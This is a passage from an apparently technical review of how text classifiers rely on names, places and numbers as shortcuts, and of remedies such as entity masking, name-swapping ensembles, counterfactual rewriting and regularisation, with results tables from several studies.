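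*Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns* (2019) tried to detect comments from covert influence campaigns. A classifier using BERT's representations wrongly flagged ordinary comments that contained keywords common in past campaigns. Replacing every named entity with its type tag consistently reduced these false alarms on comments that mentioned key names, and accuracy remained comparable. The tags covered people, places, dates and quantities, but the researchers masked all types together, so the result doesn't show how much any one type contributed.

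The most detailed measurements come from hate speech. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) ranked tokens by how strongly they were associated with hateful messages on four platforms: Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. Two annotators judged which of the top 200 were spurious. Some of the spurious words named a group ("muslim", "women", "nigerian") and others did not ("people", "country", "streets"). Ramponi and Tonelli then fine-tuned BERT on each platform and tested it on all four. They measured bias by how often the model flagged harmless messages containing a spurious word that named a group.

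They altered only the training texts, whereas the usual practice is to mask words both in training and in use. The test messages kept their original words, so identity words such as "muslim" could still influence a masked classifier's predictions through associations learned in pretraining, but not through the skew in the fine-tuning data. The figures below are averages over the four same-platform tests and the twelve cross-platform ones.

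| Training texts | F1, same platform | F1, other platforms | Harmless messages flagged, same platform | Harmless messages flagged, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.6 | 64.0 | 17.4% | 23.6% |
| Identity words removed | 72.0 | 62.6 | 13.3% | 17.2% |
| Identity words masked | 72.3 | 62.0 | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| Other spurious words removed | 72.7 | 63.9 | 18.0% | 25.6% |
| Other spurious words masked | 72.8 | 63.9 | 16.5% | 23.2% |

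Masking the identity words halved the false alarms on other platforms, and the false-alarm rate fell in all twelve cross-platform tests. But F1 also fell in eleven of those tests, so masking would have seemed to fail if judged only by out-of-domain accuracy.

The likely reason is that the skew carried over between platforms. People on different platforms direct hatred at many of the same groups, so the words for those groups help the classifier find hateful messages across platforms but also lead it to flag harmless messages that mention them. Part of the improvement may also have come from the classifier flagging fewer messages about these groups overall, including hateful ones, which the false-alarm rate alone can't rule out.

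Masking reduced false alarms more than removal did. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that when a word is removed, the model shifts its predictive value to the surrounding words, whereas a shared placeholder absorbs it. Hiding the other spurious words did little to improve accuracy or reduce bias. Those words are the closer analogue to an incidental town name, although they were a mixture of common words and platform jargon.

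### Fact verification and inference

In fact verification, the model often needs to compare names. Suntwal and colleagues started from a skew in the data, where 31 of the 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label. They trained a model on one of two datasets, FEVER or the Fake News Challenge (FNC), and tested it on both, after mapping the labels of one onto the other. The model dates from 2016 and uses fixed word vectors without BERT-style pretraining, so it may react to tags differently than a newer classifier would. The unmasked in-domain FNC score in the table comes from the 2020 follow-up by Panenghat and colleagues.

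| Masking | FNC, tested on FNC | FEVER, tested on FEVER | FEVER, tested on FNC | FNC, tested on FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 83.4% | 48.9% | 41.2% |
| Names and numbers deleted | 66.5% | 75.3% | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| Type tags | 69.4% | 76.2% | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Overlap-aware tags | 65.9% | 82.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| Overlap-aware tags and word classes | 45.5% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 51.8% |

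No single masking scheme produced both results reported in the abstract, in-domain performance "on par" and a rise of over 10% in out-of-domain accuracy. The scheme that also replaced ordinary words with broad classes raised out-of-domain accuracy by 10.6 points but lowered the in-domain score on FNC by 23.5 points. Overlap-aware tags alone lowered in-domain scores by 1.1 points on FEVER and 3.1 on FNC, and raised the score in each out-of-domain test by about 5 points.

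In Suntwal and colleagues' table, plain type tags scored 2.6 and 5.4 points below unmasked text in cross-domain accuracy, although they also write that all their masking approaches improved it. Deletion did even worse. With deletion, a model trained on FNC and tested on FEVER reached only 33.3%, the accuracy expected from guessing among three equally common labels.

Hiding names was therefore not enough to improve transfer. Marking whether the claim and the evidence shared a name did improve it. Plain tags hide this information, and a model can get it from the original text only by learning to match the words. A model could also misuse the marking by treating any shared name as a sign of support. If shared names tend to accompany support in both datasets, the out-of-domain score will rise even if the model understands the claims no better.

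The table lists the FNC scores as accuracies, but they may be on the scale of "FNC score", the competition's own weighted measure, which the introduction uses to describe one of the gains. About 73% of FNC's examples are labeled "unrelated", so if the scores are plain accuracy, a program that always answered "unrelated" would have beaten every model.

Panenghat and colleagues applied the overlap-aware tags to the inference dataset MultiNLI. The 2016 model improved by 3.6 points on familiar kinds of text and 3.4 on unfamiliar ones, while a stronger model, ESIM, lost 0.7 and 0.3 points. If masking had removed shortcuts peculiar to the training sources, it should have helped mostly on the unfamiliar texts. The nearly equal gains seem more likely to be a general benefit for a weak model, perhaps from a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers trained the 2016 model on MultiNLI and tested it on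 medical texts, masking changed its score by 0.1 points.

They also examined individual errors, and two of their three examples involve countries. The unmasked model wrongly answered "disagree" for a claim about Argentina's president, but only 55% of the relevant examples naming Argentina had that label, which is hardly a skew. For a claim beginning "U.S. confirms", the unmasked model answered "agree", even though 82% of the examples with "U.S." had the correct label, "discuss". The masked model got both right. These examples show that masking changed the predictions, but they are poor evidence that skewed country names caused the errors.

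### Fake news across years

The problem is plainer in news classifiers because the people and places in the news keep changing. Murayama and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on four collections of real and fake news: fact-checked headlines from 2007 to 2015, articles on the 2016 American election, celebrity news from 2016 and 2017, and posts about COVID-19 from 2020. They tested each model on all four collections. In a separate experiment, they trained on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested on later headlines from the same source. The first column shows the average of the four in-domain tests, and the second shows the average of the twelve tests on other collections.

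| Masking | Same collection | Other collections | Headlines from 2016 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| All names deleted | 76.8% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| Type tags for all names | 77.4% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| People's names replaced by roles | 77.4% | 60.2% | 66.4% |
| Roles for people, other names deleted | 75.6% | 59.9% | 67.1% |
| Roles for people, type tags for other names | 74.7% | 57.5% | 64.4% |

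On average, most masking schemes lowered in-domain accuracy by one to three points and raised accuracy elsewhere by two to four, but the results varied widely between datasets. The headline model scored 53.0% on COVID-19 posts without masking, barely above the 52% for always answering "real", and 68.9% with roles. When the model was trained on the posts and tested on headlines, roles raised accuracy only from 54.2% to 55.6%. On celebrity news, roles lowered accuracy whichever other collection the model had trained on. Two of the test sets are small, with about 50 election articles and 100 celebrity articles, so a single article changes accuracy by one or two points.

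The split by year is the best of these tests, because it keeps the source the same and uses 2,389 headlines. Replacing people's names with roles, while leaving places and organisations in the text, gained 2.5 points. Deleting the places, organisations and other names too gained another 0.7, or about 17 headlines, while tagging them lost 2.0. Most of the benefit therefore came from masking people's names, and there is little sign that places mattered much. The experiment gives no evidence about masking numbers. In the example that Murayama and colleagues print, the phrase "18 states" stays in every version.

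Deletion was the worst scheme in both out-of-domain tests of fact verification, but on fake news it did as well as any other scheme when classifiers were tested across collections. The tasks explain the difference, because a fake-news classifier reads only one text and doesn't need to match names. Murayama and colleagues suggest that removing names makes the classifier rely more on style. In their data, people's names were associated mostly with fake items and common phrases with real ones. A type tag still shows that a name is present, which may be why tags helped less than deletion.

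Hiding people's names made no clear difference in a more recent study of political interviews. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether American presidents had answered a question clearly. Macro-F1 was 58.5 on the original texts, 57.0 with one tag for all people and 56.6 with numbered tags. The standard deviation over three training runs was 0.6 to 1.6 points, and the test set had only 308 answers, so the small drop could easily be chance. All the test answers came from the same kind of interview as the training data. Sage and Greco point out that masking might still help with other speakers or sources, which they did not test.

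### Crisis messages and the part that masking played

Tweets about one disaster contain many names that won't help classify tweets about the next. In *Enhancing Crisis-Related Tweet Classification with Entity-Masked Language Modeling and Multi-Task Learning*, Seeberger and Riedhammer (2022) trained BERT on 50,412 tweets from 51 events and tested it on 22,003 tweets from 21 later events. Six of the task's 25 labels, such as search and rescue, count as actionable because tweets with those labels may require a response.

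Their full method raised F1 on the actionable labels by 9.9 points, but it has three components. First, they replaced hashtags, links, people, places, organisations, dates, numbers and a few other types with tags. They then continued BERT's pretraining on the tagged tweets, hiding the tags more often than ordinary words. Finally, they trained the model to predict broad and narrow labels together. They also removed these components one at a time, which separates their effects. The scores below are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

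| Version | Actionable labels, familiar events | Actionable labels, new events | All 25 labels, new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original tweets | 51.3 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Continued pretraining on original tweets | 54.6 | 22.9 | 24.5 |
| Tags only | — | 24.2 | 27.6 |
| Tags and continued pretraining on tagged tweets | 44.4 | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| The same, with broad and narrow labels together | — | 33.5 | 31.2 |

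Replacing names with tags added only 0.6 points by itself, and continued pretraining on the original tweets made the model slightly worse on new events. Combining the two, with continued pretraining on the tagged tweets, added 7.0 points, and the joint labels added the remaining 2.9. The gain from the combination fits Chiang's argument that predicting a hidden token from its surroundings weakens shortcuts based on that token. The tags' vectors may also have needed more training than fine-tuning gave them.

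For actionable labels, continued pretraining on the original tweets raised the score on familiar events by 3.3 points and lowered it on new ones. With tags, the score fell by 6.9 points on familiar events and rose by 7.0 on new ones. Seeberger and Riedhammer take this as confirmation that BERT had overfitted to the events in its training data.

The result is persuasive, but it doesn't isolate place names, because the researchers also masked hashtags. A hashtag such as "#CarlisleFloods" (an invented example) identifies an event more exactly than "Carlisle" does. Their recogniser was also unreliable on tweets, with an F1 score of 69.2 in a hand check of 300, so some names remained in the text. Even the best version scored only 33.5 on the actionable labels. The rarest of these, search and rescue, applies to 0.4% of tweets, so a few predictions can change the score noticeably.

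### Hiding figures as well as names

For numbers, the evidence from fine-tuned classifiers is thinner. Loukas and colleagues replaced figures in company filings with [NUM] or digit-shape tokens because BERT breaks long figures into pieces. A better score can come from this tidier input, so it doesn't show that the model had stopped using a shortcut. The check-worthiness system QMUL-SDS gave its classifier numeric expressions as an extra signal instead of masking them.

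The fullest comparison of numbers and places comes from finance, and it used a prompted language model instead of a fine-tuned one. Researchers who use such models to predict company outcomes worry about *look-ahead bias*, which can occur because the training data may describe the outcome and the model may recognise the company. Many therefore hide names and figures. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much useful information this destroys. They gave GPT-4o-mini 2,488 transcripts of calls between companies and investors and asked it for the probability that the rating agency S&P would lower the company's credit rating within a year. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

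Each set of scores was evaluated by how much the actual frequency of downgrades rose with the score. With the original transcripts, companies whose score was one standard deviation higher were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded.

| Version of the transcript | Rise in downgrade risk per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 points |
| All names and numbers tagged | 4.7 points |
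| All names and numbers hidden, text paraphrased if still identifiable | 4.9 points |
| Tagged, except numbers and dates | 5.8 points |
| Tagged, except companies, people and nationalities | 5.8 points |
| Tagged, except places | 4.9 points |
| Tagged, except other names | 5.1 points |

The first three estimates each have a standard error of about one point, so small gaps between them mean little. A regression that included two scores gives stronger evidence. In it, the score from the original text kept its predictive value, and the score from the tagged text added nothing.

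Restoring the numbers recovered 1.1 of the 1.4 points lost to tagging, and restoring the places recovered 0.2. Part of this difference may arise because the transcripts contain far more numbers and company names than place names. But Wu and colleagues also show why the figures and names matter. A plan to lay off 10,000 people is bad news from a struggling retailer and may be good news from a profitable technology company, but tagging turns both announcements into the same sentence.

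To see what changed, the researchers had the model rate ten aspects of credit risk and quote a passage in support of each rating. They attribute about 59% of the loss to passages that the model still quoted but rated differently after masking, and the rest to passages that it dropped or replaced with others. Where both versions had evidence, the model mostly judged the masked transcript to show more risk. Place names mattered too. The model found evidence of country risk in 46% fewer cases after tagging, as might be expected if the text no longer names the country.

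Tagging didn't hide the companies well. GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 67% of tagged transcripts, compared with 9% after the more thorough treatment with paraphrasing, yet the two versions lost about the same amount of predictive value. GPT-4o and o3-mini showed a similar loss. The experiment shows what a classifier may lose when the numbers are real evidence, but it can't show whether masking removes a frequency shortcut, because none of these models had been fine-tuned on the transcripts.

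A narrower mask can avoid some of that loss. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) uses a language model to score analysts' reports on companies, then relates the scores to changes in the analysts' target prices (the share prices they forecast). It masks the company's name, the target prices and any statement that the target has gone up or down, but keeps the other forecasts and valuation figures. The masked numbers restate the outcome under study, as "8/10" in a film review restates the label, while the numbers it keeps are part of the analyst's reasoning.

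*Poli-Bias* (2026) used fictional countries to separate the effect of hiding a name from the effect of odd placeholder wording. Language models judged material about pairs of countries in conflict. When Claude was the judge, masking the names of real countries lowered the scores by 0.25 points. Masking fictional countries, about which Claude could know nothing, lowered them by 0.05 points, so placeholder wording explains about a fifth of the change. The remaining 0.20 points could come from prejudice about the real countries or from legitimate knowledge of them, and the paper says that its design cannot distinguish the two.

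The masking had to go well beyond country names. When the researchers replaced only those, another judge, GLM-4.7, identified both countries in 45% of the active conflicts. The share fell to 10% after they also masked nationalities, capitals, leaders and characteristic places.

### When masking costs accuracy

The table below shows the main comparisons. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy or F1 unless marked otherwise, and a dash means there is no figure to compare. The changes for Murayama and colleagues and for Ramponi and Tonelli are the averages given earlier.

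| Study and task | What was hidden | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change | Reliance measured directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suntwal and colleagues, fact verification | Names and numbers, type tags | +0.4 and −7.2 | −2.6 and −5.4 | No |
| The same | Names and numbers, overlap-aware tags | −3.1 and −1.1 | +4.7 and +5.3 | No |
| Panenghat and colleagues, inference with ESIM | Names and numbers, overlap-aware tags | −0.7 | −0.3 | No |
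| Murayama and colleagues, fake news | People, replaced by roles | −1.3 | +3.4 | No |
| Seeberger and Riedhammer, actionable tweets | Names, numbers and hashtags, tags only | — | +0.6 | No |
| The same | The same, with continued pretraining | −6.9 | +7.0 | No |
| Ramponi and Tonelli, hate speech | Identity words, in training only | −1.3 | −2.0 | Yes: false alarms on other platforms fell from 23.6% to 11.8% |
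| Dayanik and Padó, political claims | People's names and pronouns, in training | About the same | Better | Yes: gap between frequent and rare actors shrank |
| *Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns* | All named entities, type tags | About the same | — | Yes: fewer false alarms on key names |
| Sage and Greco, evasive answers | People | −1.5 to −1.9 | — | No |
| Wu and colleagues, credit downgrades | Names and numbers | Rise in risk per standard deviation fell from 6.1 to 4.7 points | — | No |

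Masking lowers accuracy only slightly when the rest of the text is enough to determine the label. A classifier can still identify a political claim without knowing who made it, and fake headlines often have a recognisable style regardless of whom they are about. Accuracy falls more when the classifier has to compare names, as in fact verification with plain tags, or when a number determines how to read the sentence around it, as in the layoff example.

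A fall in in-domain accuracy can also have a harmless cause. Suppose the invented hotel-review classifier is tested on 1,000 held-back reviews. It gets 960 right from their wording. The other 40 are too vague to judge ("It was what you'd expect"), but each mentions a town whose training reviews matched its label 75% of the time. Relying on the towns, the unmasked classifier gets 30 of these right, while the masked one has to guess and gets 20. In a new collection, the result depends on how the towns and labels go together there:

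| Test reviews | Vague reviews right, unmasked | Vague reviews right, masked | Effect of masking on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same skew as in training | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 | −1 point |
| No skew | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | None |
| Skew reversed | 10 of 40 | 20 of 40 | +1 point |

The unmasked classifier got those ten extra reviews right by relying on the shortcut, so its advantage in in-domain accuracy disappears when the skew does. Masking removes the same reliance in all three rows, although accuracy falls in the first, stays the same in the second and rises in the third.

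*Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (2023) fine-tunes BERT to tell translated texts from texts originally written in the same language, a distinction that shouldn't depend on the people and places mentioned. It then replaces names with tags, fine-tunes BERT again, and treats any fall in accuracy as a measure of how much the classifier had relied on the names. This measure is valid only if the names carry no genuine evidence of whether a text is translated. Unfamiliar tags may also cause some of the fall, and the software that finds names may have missed some that the classifier can still use.

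If the 40 vague reviews had contained ratings instead of towns ("Saw it on Tuesday. 3/10."), masking would have lowered in-domain accuracy just the same, but it would also have lowered accuracy on every new collection where reviewers give ratings. An engineer who sees accuracy fall after masking should therefore repeat the comparison on data from another source or period. On the crisis tweets, masking hurt performance on familiar events but improved it on new ones, which suggests that it removed a shortcut. Plain tags on FEVER lowered performance by 7.2 points in-domain and 2.6 points on FNC, which suggests that they removed useful evidence.

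The share of training texts that are masked also matters. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) varied this share and found that masking cues in 30% of the texts gave the best score on clean test texts, while 50% gave the best scores on deliberately altered ones. The paper attributes the loss from heavier masking to the removal of informative cues along with spurious ones. Masking a place name or number in only some of the training texts would likewise let the classifier still use it, but make it a less reliable predictor of the label.

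A test on new data can miss a shortcut if that data has the same skew as the training data. In Ramponi and Tonelli's experiment, masking identity words slightly lowered accuracy on the original platform and on the others, as it would if the words were useful evidence. Only the count of harmless messages flagged as hateful showed that the classifier had been using those words against the people they describe.

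## Reducing reliance while keeping the numbers and names

Masking removes place names and numbers from every text, even where they are needed, as in a flood message that has to reach the right control room or a review whose only evidence is its score. Engineers can instead leave the text alone and reduce the classifier's reliance on them. Adversarial training on the court cases did this, as did switching off attention heads and rebalancing the training data around discovered patterns. Other methods vary the name, subtract its contribution, let less information about it through, or restrict what fine-tuning can change.

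### Predicting on copies with other names

Besides measuring how name swaps change predictions, *What's in a Name?* proposes a defence called RESEMBLE, which needs no retraining. A named-entity recogniser finds the names in a new text. The program then makes one or more copies with a standard name in place of each original, using names on which the classifier did well in validation, such as Microsoft for companies. It runs the classifier on the original and on the M copies, and combines the results:

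P(label) ∝ (1 − q) · P₀ + q · (P₀ × P₁ × … × P_M)^(1/(M+1))

P₀ is the label's probability for the original text, P₁ to P_M are its probabilities for the copies, and q is the probability that the recogniser labelled the names correctly. If q is low, the program gives the copies little weight.

Suppose the hotel-review classifier gives a 0.90 probability of "positive" with "Leeds" and 0.40 with the standard name "Hull". With q = 1 and one copy, the combined probability is 0.71. RESEMBLE also flattens the original's probabilities first to correct for overconfidence, lowering the result to 0.59. The same review with "Hull" as its original name would still be classified as negative, so averaging reduces the difference between towns but doesn't remove it. Predicting from the standard copy alone would remove it, but would make every missed name matter more.

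The table shows how using one standard name affects F-scores (0 to 100) on two tasks. The last two rows use the least and most favourable name for each text, as in the swap experiment.

| Names in the test texts | Paraphrase detection, before | After | Grammar correction, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 | 85.2 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Random | 85.5 | 85.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| Least favourable | 79.9 | 82.7 | 36.5 | 47.1 |
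| Most favourable | 90.0 | 86.9 | 58.3 | 55.4 |

On paraphrases, the gap between the best and worst names shrank from 10.1 points to 4.2. This probably overstates the improvement, because those names appear to have been the ones that most affected the original classifier, and different names might lower the combined classifier's performance more. One standard name worked about as well as three, so the main drawback is having to run the classifier twice on each text that contains a name.

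The study tested the defence on names of organisations and people, although it had also found that swapping countries changed grammar corrections. The defence would not help if the classifier relies on the mere presence of a place name. It also assumes that the right label stays the same after a swap, which would be wrong when the task is to choose a control room or read the score in a film review.

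### Rewriting the text around the name

Jin and colleagues change the training set instead. Their method, CoBA, keeps the suspect word and rewrites the text around it to fit a different label:

1. GPT-4o-mini breaks a training text into short statements with a subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger / feels / incredibly fresh".
2. Five classifiers trained on the original data each supply the five words that most affected their prediction. Words that most of the classifiers share count as genuine, and the others count as suspect. An engineer can add suspect words by hand.
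3. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the statements containing genuine words to fit another label. Statements with suspect words stay as they are. The program shuffles the remaining statements and deletes a few.
4. GPT-4o-mini turns the statements back into a text, which joins the training set under its new label.

In one example, a lukewarm film review complained that a story set in 1963 had music and dialogue from later years. The rewritten review was positive but kept the dates and the complaint about them. If every hotel review that mentions Leeds gets one copy with the opposite sentiment and the name kept, the 15 positive and 5 negative reviews become 20 of each, and the name's z falls to zero. Masking does not balance the counts.

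However, the sorting rule is most likely to miss the strongest shortcuts. If most of the five classifiers rely on "Leeds", the rule counts it as genuine, and it may be rewritten along with the opinion. The engineer would have to add such shortcuts by hand. Keeping a film score while reversing the rest of the review would also produce a contradictory text.

Jin and colleagues tested CoBA on reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment, and BERT's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.2%. Part of the gain may come from the test's similarity to CoBA, which also creates texts by reversing the label of existing ones. With CoBA, the AUROC (how well a model's scores separate two groups) of a model trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2 rose from 63.2 to 83.2. But AugGPT, which only paraphrases the training texts and keeps their labels, reached 83.0, so more varied training data could explain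 nearly all of that gain.

CoBA also swaps gendered words, and the results can be compared with masking. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes where 50 is neutral, BERT scored 59.0. It scored 60.8 after further training with gendered words masked, and 52.0 with CoBA. Jin and colleagues did not test place names or numbers separately. CoBA takes more computation than masking because it requires five extra classifiers and several language-model calls per training text, but it adds none when the finished classifier is in use.

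### Giving names their own branch

Fake-news classifiers have to work on future news, where the skew of a name may have reversed. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted this in posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Three of their examples are cities:

| City | Share of posts that were fake, 2010 to 2017 | Share of posts that were fake, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
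| Nanjing | 69% of 158 | 8% of 51 |
| Hong Kong | 73% of 212 | 27% of 59 |
| Beijing | 51% of 543 | 32% of 197 |

Their method trains two networks together. The detector reads the whole post and produces a score r_P, while the entity branch reads only the names found by a recogniser and produces r_E. During training, the predicted probability that the post is fake is

σ(0.8 · r_P + 0.2 · r_E)

where σ turns a score into a probability. The loss on this combined prediction trains both networks, and an additional loss with a weight of 0.2 trains the entity branch to predict the label by itself. At prediction time, the engineer drops the entity branch and uses σ(r_P). The idea is that the entity branch absorbs the skew of the names, leaving the detector to learn from everything else.

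A calculation for an idealised case suggests that the detector still gives the name its full weight and gives the rest of the text only 25% more. Suppose the name and the rest of the text are independent evidence, worth n and c in log-odds, and the labels are equally common. The combined score should then be n + c, while the additional loss pushes r_E towards n. Solving 0.8 · r_P + 0.2 · n = n + c gives a detector score of r_P = n + 1.25c.

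For a post about Nanjing, n is about 0.8 (the log-odds of 69%). If the writing style points towards "real" with c = −1, an ordinary detector would give a 45% probability of "fake" and the new one 39%, compared with 27% if the name were ignored. Real training can weight the name and the style differently, because it stops before either loss reaches its minimum.

The measured gains were modest too. With training data up to 2017 and test data from 2018, the method raised BERT's macro-F1 from 76.0 to 77.1 on Weibo and from 78.7 to 79.7 on GossipCop, a collection of English celebrity news. Across five detectors, the gains were 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and 0.1 to 1.1 on GossipCop. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on GossipCop to its longer articles, which are about five times the length of Weibo posts and contain more clues besides names. One of the five detectors already used gradient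 reversal to discourage event-specific features, and the method still raised its score by 2.1 points on Weibo.

They also tested the method on ten months of posts from a working detection system, with 30,977 real posts and 774 fake ones. Business rules prevented them from publishing the scores, so they report only relative changes. Macro-F1 rose by 0.6% to 2.6%, and F1 on fake posts rose by 1.1% to 6.5%. One detector's accuracy fell by 0.8%.

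These results don't isolate the effect of the entity branch, because Zhu and colleagues also randomly deleted or masked 10% of the words or names during training and did not test the two changes separately. Some of the gain may therefore come from the random masking. They also did not compare the method with ordinary name masking or report results for places separately from other names. The method has a practical advantage over masking, since it needs the recogniser only for training. The branch is then removed, so the detector's input does not depend on whether the recogniser would catch a village name in a new post.

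### Letting less of the name through

Relation extraction labels the relation between two marked names or other items in a sentence, such as "investor" for Microsoft and OpenAI. In *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) reduce how much information about these items reaches the main model.

The model normally starts with a vector x for each token. For every token in a marked item, a small network turns x into a mean μ and a spread σ (here a number, not the function above), and the program draws a random vector around that mean:

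z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution

It then replaces x with (1 − β)x + βz. Mensah and colleagues set β to 0.5, so half of the new vector comes from the original and half from the noisy version. Other tokens stay unchanged. The training loss adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss, which for each number in z is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes z noise that carries no information about the name. The classification loss favors keeping that information in z whenever the name helps to predict the relation. However, the penalty does not limit the half of the original vector that bypasses z, so the model can probably still identify many names.

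Mensah and colleagues compared this method with type tags, substitution of other names, and an earlier method that replaces each name's vector with the centre of a region formed by similar names. The three datasets cover general text (TACRED), company filings (REFinD) and biomedical articles (BioRED). For the "swapped" tests, the researchers replaced the marked items with others of the same type that did not occur in training. These are the F1 scores for RoBERTa-Large, averaged over three runs:

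| Treatment | TACRED | TACRED, swapped | REFinD | REFinD, swapped | BioRED | BioRED, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 61.5 | 75.1 | 72.7 | 57.7 | 47.9 |
| Type tags | 62.0 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 45.7 |
| Other names substituted | 67.1 | 61.2 | 73.5 | 71.9 | 56.9 | 46.8 |
| Centre of similar names | 70.5 | 67.5 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 57.3 | 52.5 |
| Variational method | 70.7 | 67.2 | 75.4 | 74.4 | 63.0 | 52.5 |

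On TACRED, type tags lowered the ordinary score by 8.8 points and did not improve the score on swapped names. The variational method kept the ordinary score and added 5.7 points on swapped names. This comparison is the strongest evidence that keeping part of a name can work better than masking it. With RoBERTa, the variational method was no better than the earlier method on two of the three swapped tests, but it was better on all three with LUKE, a model designed to represent names.

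The scores on BioRED with swapped names are harder to interpret. Changing the names should hardly affect a model that receives only type tags, yet its score fell by 9.5 points, almost as much as the untreated model's 9.8-point loss. Something other than the names must have changed, perhaps the mix of test sentences. On TACRED, the model with tags lost only 1.4 points, so most of the untreated model's 9.3-point loss there seems to come from the names.

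This is also the only method in this group with separate results for relations that involve places and dates. These results are for LUKE on swapped TACRED sentences, and they compare the variational method only with the earlier one. Accuracy on a person's country of residence rose from 5.8% to 48.1%, on city of residence from 40.3% to 54.3%, and on date of death from 23.1% to 59.0%. It fell slightly for the city of a company's headquarters, from 67.1% to 65.9%, and more for its founding date, from 86.1% to 80.6%. Some of these relations are rare, so a few sentences can change their scores a lot.

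Mensah and colleagues also propose using the spread (σ²) to measure reliance, where a low value means the model depends more on the name than on its context. Founding dates in company filings tended to have a high spread, and words such as "incorporated" mattered to the prediction. This fits their interpretation, but a high spread can't rule out reliance on the name, because half of the name's vector bypasses the noise.

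### Holding the model near its pretrained state

If fine-tuning turns "movie" into a negative word by moving its representation, an engineer can restrict that movement. Chew and colleagues tested four ways of doing so:

- Freeze the pretrained model and train only the final step that picks the label.
- Freeze it, but also train a set of artificial prompt vectors that the model processes with the text.
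- Train everything, with a penalty on the cosine distance between each token's current representation and its pretrained one.
- Train everything, with a penalty on changes to the weights, Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ⁰ is the pretrained value of weight i.

The table shows accuracy after training on the filtered Amazon and Jigsaw data. "Same skew" means test texts filtered the same way, and "no skew" means unfiltered texts that contain "book", "movie" or "people".

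| Training | Amazon, same skew | Amazon, no skew | Jigsaw, same skew | Jigsaw, no skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Frozen model with prompt vectors | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Penalty on representations | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on weights | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
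| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The penalty on weights lowered the score by 0.4 points on Amazon reviews with the same skew and raised it by 38 points on reviews without the skew. It did nearly as well on Jigsaw, even though Chew and colleagues had tuned its strength on Amazon. They apparently had results from unskewed data when they chose that strength, which an engineer with a single skewed dataset would not have. Prompt vectors also worked well, but took 100 passes through the training data instead of six.

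These results concern common words perfectly skewed toward one label. Chew and colleagues detected "Canada" as a natural shortcut but did not test whether the penalties removed it. The penalties may work because "movie" stays close to "film", so a classifier that treats one as negative will tend to treat the other the same way, which the reviews that mention films contradict. By the same reasoning, a penalty should help with "Leeds" if other towns tend to appear with the other label, but do little if place names as a group go with one label. It also can't remove associations a name acquired in pretraining.

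### Rebuilding keywords from context

Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, mask words during training only, and use the masked texts for two extra exercises. The program first picks ten keywords per label, either by how concentrated they are in one class or by how much attention a trained classifier gives them. For each training text, it then makes two altered copies:

- In one, it hides each keyword with a probability of 0.5 and trains the model to predict the hidden words from the rest of the text.
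- In the other, it hides each word that isn't a keyword with a probability of 0.9 and trains the classifier to give every label the same probability.

The total loss is

L = L(label) + λ₁ · L(hidden keywords) + λ₂ · KL(equal probabilities ‖ prediction without context)

where KL measures how far the prediction is from equal probabilities, and both λs are 0.001 or less. Predicting the keywords continues BERT's pretraining on exactly the words most likely to become shortcuts, which is what Chiang's argument recommends. The other exercise discourages the classifier from being confident about a label when it has little more than the keywords.

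Moon and colleagues trained BERT on film or food reviews and tested it on the other collections. Their method raised average accuracy over six combinations of training and test collections from 82.8% to 87.5%. The largest gain, from 67.6% to 80.0%, was for a model trained on food reviews and tested on short film reviews. In-domain accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. They also tried training the classifier to predict the correct labels from texts with the keywords hidden, which resembles ordinary masking, but this worked less well than training it to predict the keywords.

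The benefit of choosing the right keywords is less clear. With only the exercise that lowers confidence, the average over the six tests was 84.7% for keywords chosen by attention and 85.7% for random words. With only the prediction exercise, keywords chosen by attention did better, at 85.4% against 84.3%. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from hiding words in general, though Moon and colleagues did not test random words with both exercises together.

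A two-label task gets only 20 keywords, so the list would leave out most towns and exact figures. Selection by frequency did pick "305" from a set of product reviews, probably because of a sports watch, the Forerunner 305. An engineer could add suspect names by hand. But discouraging the model from being confident without context could also hurt performance on very short texts such as "Need help, Carlisle", where the keyword is most of the evidence.

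### What each method needs

None of these methods requires a hand-made list of suspect tokens, but they differ in what else they need and in how closely the shortcuts they were tested on resemble a town name or number that appears disproportionately with one label.

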